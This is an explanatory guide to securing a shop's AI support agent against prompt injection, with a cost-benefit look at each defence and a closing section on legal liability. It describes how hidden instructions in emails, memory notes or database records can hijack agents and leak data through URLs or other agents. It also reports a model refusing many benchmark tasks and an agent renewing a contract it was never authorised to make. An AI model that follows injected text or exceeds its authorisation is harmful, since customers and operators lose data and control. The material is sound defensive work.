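Suppose the online shop has grown and given its support agent more freedom. The agent can read emails from outside the company, read and change all 200,000 customer records, and browse the web to check on parcels. It handles 1,000 emails a day.

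### Four questions about the support agent

Clinton would first ask what untrusted content the agent reads. Every email and web page is untrusted, and so are parts of the customer records, because customers type their own delivery notes.

He would then ask what the agent can do and on whose behalf it acts. It can change any record, reply to anyone and contact any website, and it uses a service account with permissions on the whole customer table.

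Clinton calculates the blast radius by multiplying scope by severity. One hijacked run could copy or corrupt 200,000 records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests also considering the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. In this case, the agent could send the whole table outside the company before that happened.

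The last question is how well the company can observe the agent. If the database logs only the service account's name, the security team can see that the agent read every record but not which email caused it to do so.

The design does badly on all four questions, but it can be fixed. Clinton uses the questions to find the conditions under which he would approve an agent.

### One record per run

The shop first restricts access to its customer table. When an email arrives, ordinary software outside the model matches the sender's address to an account. It then issues a token that gives access only to that customer's record and expires after a few minutes. If the model requests another record, the database rejects the request.

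Suppose each malicious email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, and an attacker sends 1,000 of them. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

The new token doesn't change this chance, but it changes what the attacker gets.

| | Whole table | One record per run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one email succeeds | 63% | 63% |
| Most records that one successful email can expose | 200,000 | 1 |
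| Expected number of records exposed | about 126,000 | 1 |
| Records exposed if all 1,000 emails succeed | 200,000 | 1,000 |

A better model would help much less. If the shop kept the old design and switched to a model ten times as resistant, the chance of a successful attack would fall to 9.5%, but the expected loss would still be about 19,000 records.

The one record the agent can open is normally the attacker's own. To open another customer's record, the attacker would have to forge that customer's email address, so the shop should reject emails with forged senders and reply only to the address on file.

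The limit holds only if each run starts fresh. If the agent keeps notes between emails, a single poisoned note could affect all 1,000 runs in a day, each of which opens a different record. The shop therefore has to turn off shared memory or let the agent save only a few fixed fields.

This design has drawbacks. Engineers have to build the software that issues the tokens, and customers who write from a new address have to wait for a person to identify them. The agent also can't detect fraud that involves several accounts.

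### Removing actions and closing exits

The agent can still damage the one record it opens, so the shop removes the tools for deleting a record, changing its email address and exporting data. Clinton recommends this for any outcome a company especially fears, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. He warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may find another way to do the same thing. For example, the support agent could delete records through the shop's admin site if its browser were logged in there. Removing actions also leaves more work for staff, and somebody has to watch for updates that add new actions. OpenAI advises blocking any new action until its owner has reviewed it.

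An agent with open web access can also leak stolen data by including it in the address of a page it requests. The shop needs web access only to track parcels, so it sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only the courier's tracking site. In a set-up that Anthropic describes, the agent can't bypass the proxy because its container has no other network connection, and even a direct lookup of a domain name fails.

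Clinton calls an egress allowlist the strongest control against prompt injection, since a hijacked agent still has to get the data out. For this agent, the limit on records probably limits the damage more, because replies leave through the shop's own mail system, which the proxy doesn't affect. Data could also leave through the tracking site if visitors can type delivery instructions there. The allowlist's main drawback is that parcel lookups will fail whenever the courier moves to a new domain, until somebody updates the list.

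The shop also keeps access tokens out of the agent's environment and has the proxy add them to requests. An attacker who hijacks the agent then can't steal a token and use it later. But a hijacked agent can still use the access while it runs, so the shop still needs the record limit. The proxy also becomes a valuable target.

### Virtual machines and endpoint security

A virtual machine would add very little protection here, because the support agent doesn't run code. It would become worthwhile if the shop let the agent write and run scripts to analyse spreadsheets that customers attach. However, it would use extra memory, add start-up time and hide those scripts from the shop's security software.

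A virtual machine hides the programs inside it from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which many companies install on every computer to watch running programs for signs of an attack. EDR relies on the host's operating system for this information, so it detects the virtual machine only as one large process. Anthropic's customers raised this problem with Cowork, and the company advises other developers to plan early for discussing it with their own customers.

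A company has a few ways to deal with the conflict, none of them free:

- It can install a second copy of the security software inside the virtual machine. Code that takes control of the virtual machine might switch that copy off, and the copy needs its own network connection to send reports.
- It can record everything that crosses the boundary, such as tool calls, network requests and files. Cowork's record of tool calls, for example, shows that the agent ran a script but may not show what the script did.
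- It can use an operating-system sandbox instead, which leaves the agent's programs visible to EDR but shares the host's kernel.

Logging what enters and leaves a virtual machine is probably enough if the machine lasts for one task and holds one customer's spreadsheet. Installing security software inside it is easier to justify when the machine runs for weeks and contains an employee's files.

### Approval, logs and the off switch

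Suppose each of the 1,000 daily emails leads to four tool calls. Approving every call would mean 4,000 decisions a day, or 67 hours of work at a minute each, and the clerks would soon stop reading the calls before approving them. If the shop requires approval only for actions it can't easily reverse, such as paying a refund, the clerks might have 30 decisions a day, which would take half an hour.

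The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer what the proposed action would do, what it would change and where it would send anything. A clerk can more easily judge a request that says "pay £40 to this customer's card" than one that gives only the name of a payment tool.

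Requiring a person to approve an agent's action doesn't undo anything the agent did earlier. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person can stop a reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them some other way.

A spending limit can miss problems too. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter a new contract. The company therefore needs rules about new commitments as well as amounts.

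Logs help the shop find out what happened in an attack, though they don't prevent one. OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the tool and destination it used, any approvals, and the result. With these details, the shop could tell whether the agent or a clerk issued a bad refund and trace it to a particular email. The six agencies also advise keeping agents from writing to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't hide what it did. Logs can't show that an authorised call was malicious, and they may accumulate customers' private messages. Cowork's activity stream includes the text of prompts by default, while Claude Code's includes it only if the company opts in.

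An off switch has to stop the agent's current work and cancel its access. OpenAI points out that ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. The shop should therefore practise using the switch by planting a harmless instruction and measuring the time between the alert and the agent's last successful request. Tokens that expire after five minutes would reduce the damage from a slow response.

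The switch also needs settings that stop only some of the agent's activity. Turning the agent off completely would leave the staff to handle 1,000 emails a day, so they might hesitate to do it on a weak suspicion. Clinton recommends planning in advance how to disable one type of action, one group's access or the whole system.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some designs try to stop untrusted text from causing harmful actions in the first place. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea to a whole session. An agent may have no more than two of these properties at once:

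- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also covers changes to data, so it applies to fraudulent refunds and deleted records as well as data theft.

The original support agent has all three properties. Meta discusses an email assistant with the same problem and suggests three fixes. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. A support agent has to read strangers' mail, so the shop can use only the last two. It could have one agent answer general questions with no access to records, and another draft replies about orders for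 a clerk to send.

An agent may also change its properties partway through a session if the change blocks the path of an attack. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

A similar control blocks dangerous combinations of tools. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this on 544 cases in which an attacker tries to steal data and the agent has already fallen for the attack. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, the attacks' success rate fell from 100% to zero. When the list left out one pair of tools, the rate rose to 39.9%. A company with dozens of tools could easily miss a pair.

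The main strength of Meta's rule is that it's simple enough for a product team to apply in a meeting. But under the rule, access to one customer's record counts the same as access to 200,000, so a company also needs to ask how much damage the agent could do. Meta reports no test results for the rule and says that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule would also fail if the person reviewing the agent's actions approved everything.

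### CaMeL and quarantined readers

A more technical approach lets the agent use untrusted text without letting that text control its actions. The simplest version is a quarantined reader. In an example from *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never reads the reports itself. A separate model with no access to files, tools or the network reads each page and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Ordinary software converts any other answer to "unclear".

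The support agent could use such a reader to check whether a tracking page shows a parcel as delivered. If the reader can give only three answers, the page can pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the main agent per check. That is far too little to carry an instruction to export the customer table. But a false "no" could still get someone a refund for a parcel that arrived.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, extends this idea to tasks with many steps:

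1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. It never reads the untrusted text.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

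For instance, the interpreter can block the agent's call to send a private file if an email has changed the destination address (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

CaMeL assumes the user is trustworthy. This is a problem for customer support, where the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. The shop would have to write the request itself, for example "answer this email about an order". The program could then have one branch for late parcels, another for double charges, and a third that passes everything else to a clerk.

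#### Results and lost usefulness

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent gives work to several others, and found that protecting each agent separately leaves a gap. In one demonstration, a database contained a hidden instruction to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The main agent never acted on the instruction, but included a summary of the data in its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

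Multi-CaMeL is a control that passes instructions and data between agents separately. Its tests covered office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeed: no CaMeL | Attacks that succeed: CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
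| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The task results are for runs without an attack. Those for Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 tasks it refused, possibly because it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

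On average, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but most of that improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL would have lowered the shop's task completion rate by 13 percentage points without stopping any additional attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed. The main reason to use CaMeL is therefore its design, which limits what an attack can do however persuasive its wording.

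How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on its work. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the model had to write its whole plan before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step when a tool result showed that the task needed one. Support emails fall into fairly predictable types, so the shop might lose less than a company that uses agents for open-ended research.

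Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also showed that an attacker can influence which branch of its plan an agent follows. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it. The support agent has the same weakness if its plan includes a refund for undelivered parcels, because a customer can falsely claim that a parcel never arrived.

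There is little evidence yet on how well these designs resist attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) ran a small test of Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules, but had not yet tested CaMeL. Attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time at first and 2.6% after they were adapted to the defence. By comparison, adaptive attacks have succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences that rely on the model.

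Newer designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that takes the security rules into account when it plans, so it breaks them less often. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of untrusted data, such as a courier's report, instead of asking for approval of each action that follows.

### What official guidance recommends

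The six-agency guidance of May 2026 is the most restrictive official advice. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. They also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, issuing credentials that expire when the job is done, and widening access in stages.

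The original support agent clearly fails this test. The redesigned one might fail too, because even one customer's record is personal data. The agencies also suggest considering whether a company needs an agent at all. A page where customers can track their parcels might prevent many of the emails the shop receives, at much lower risk.

The US standards agency NIST has a narrower project on agents' identity and authorisation. In a February 2026 concept paper, it proposes adapting existing identity standards, such as OAuth, so that a company can tell which agent is acting, what it may do and for whom. This would help the shop issue and check its one-record tokens, but not decide which tasks are too risky for an agent.

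OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes hijacked goals, misused tools, and abuse of identity and privileges in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. An earlier OWASP list for language models attributed "excessive agency" to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and recommended reducing all three. The lists are useful for checking whether a design has overlooked a type of attack. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for this purpose, but they go further and tell companies to keep agents away from sensitive work altogether.

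Vendors disagree with that limit. Clinton would accept a known, limited risk, partly because refusals drive employees to unapproved agents. Anthropic and OpenAI profit when companies use more agents, but the concern about unapproved agents is reasonable.

The recommendations also differ in smaller ways. The agencies want companies to monitor an agent's prompts, memory and internal reasoning, while OpenAI recommends keeping as little sensitive content as possible. The agencies also want every agent to be a separate actor with its own keys. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suspects the answer will be a mixture.

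### Who answers for an agent's actions?

The company that deploys an agent usually answers for what it does. An agent is not a legal person, so customers can't sue it and regulators can't fine it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would easily apply to a support agent that promises a refund.

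Since January 2026, California law has barred one version of the airline's argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm or that somebody else shares the blame.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK equivalent, a company that decides why and how to use personal data has to keep it secure, even if a vendor processes it. If a shop's AI support agent leaked customers' records, the shop would normally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator. It would need good logs to identify whose records had leaked.

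Regulators have generally said that existing law covers AI. In a joint statement in 2023, four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said that their powers apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The six cybersecurity agencies tell companies to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. A customer keeps any claim against the shop, whichever manager such a policy makes responsible for the support agent.

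OpenAI also says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, a position that favours vendors like itself. A company might still recover some of its losses if the vendor broke their contract or supplied a defective product, so it should check the limits on liability before signing.

The law is less settled on contracts that an agent makes without permission. Under US federal law, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. If OpenAI's invoice agent renewed the subscription, the company might argue that it never authorised the renewal. The supplier could reply that the company had given the agent the means to pay.
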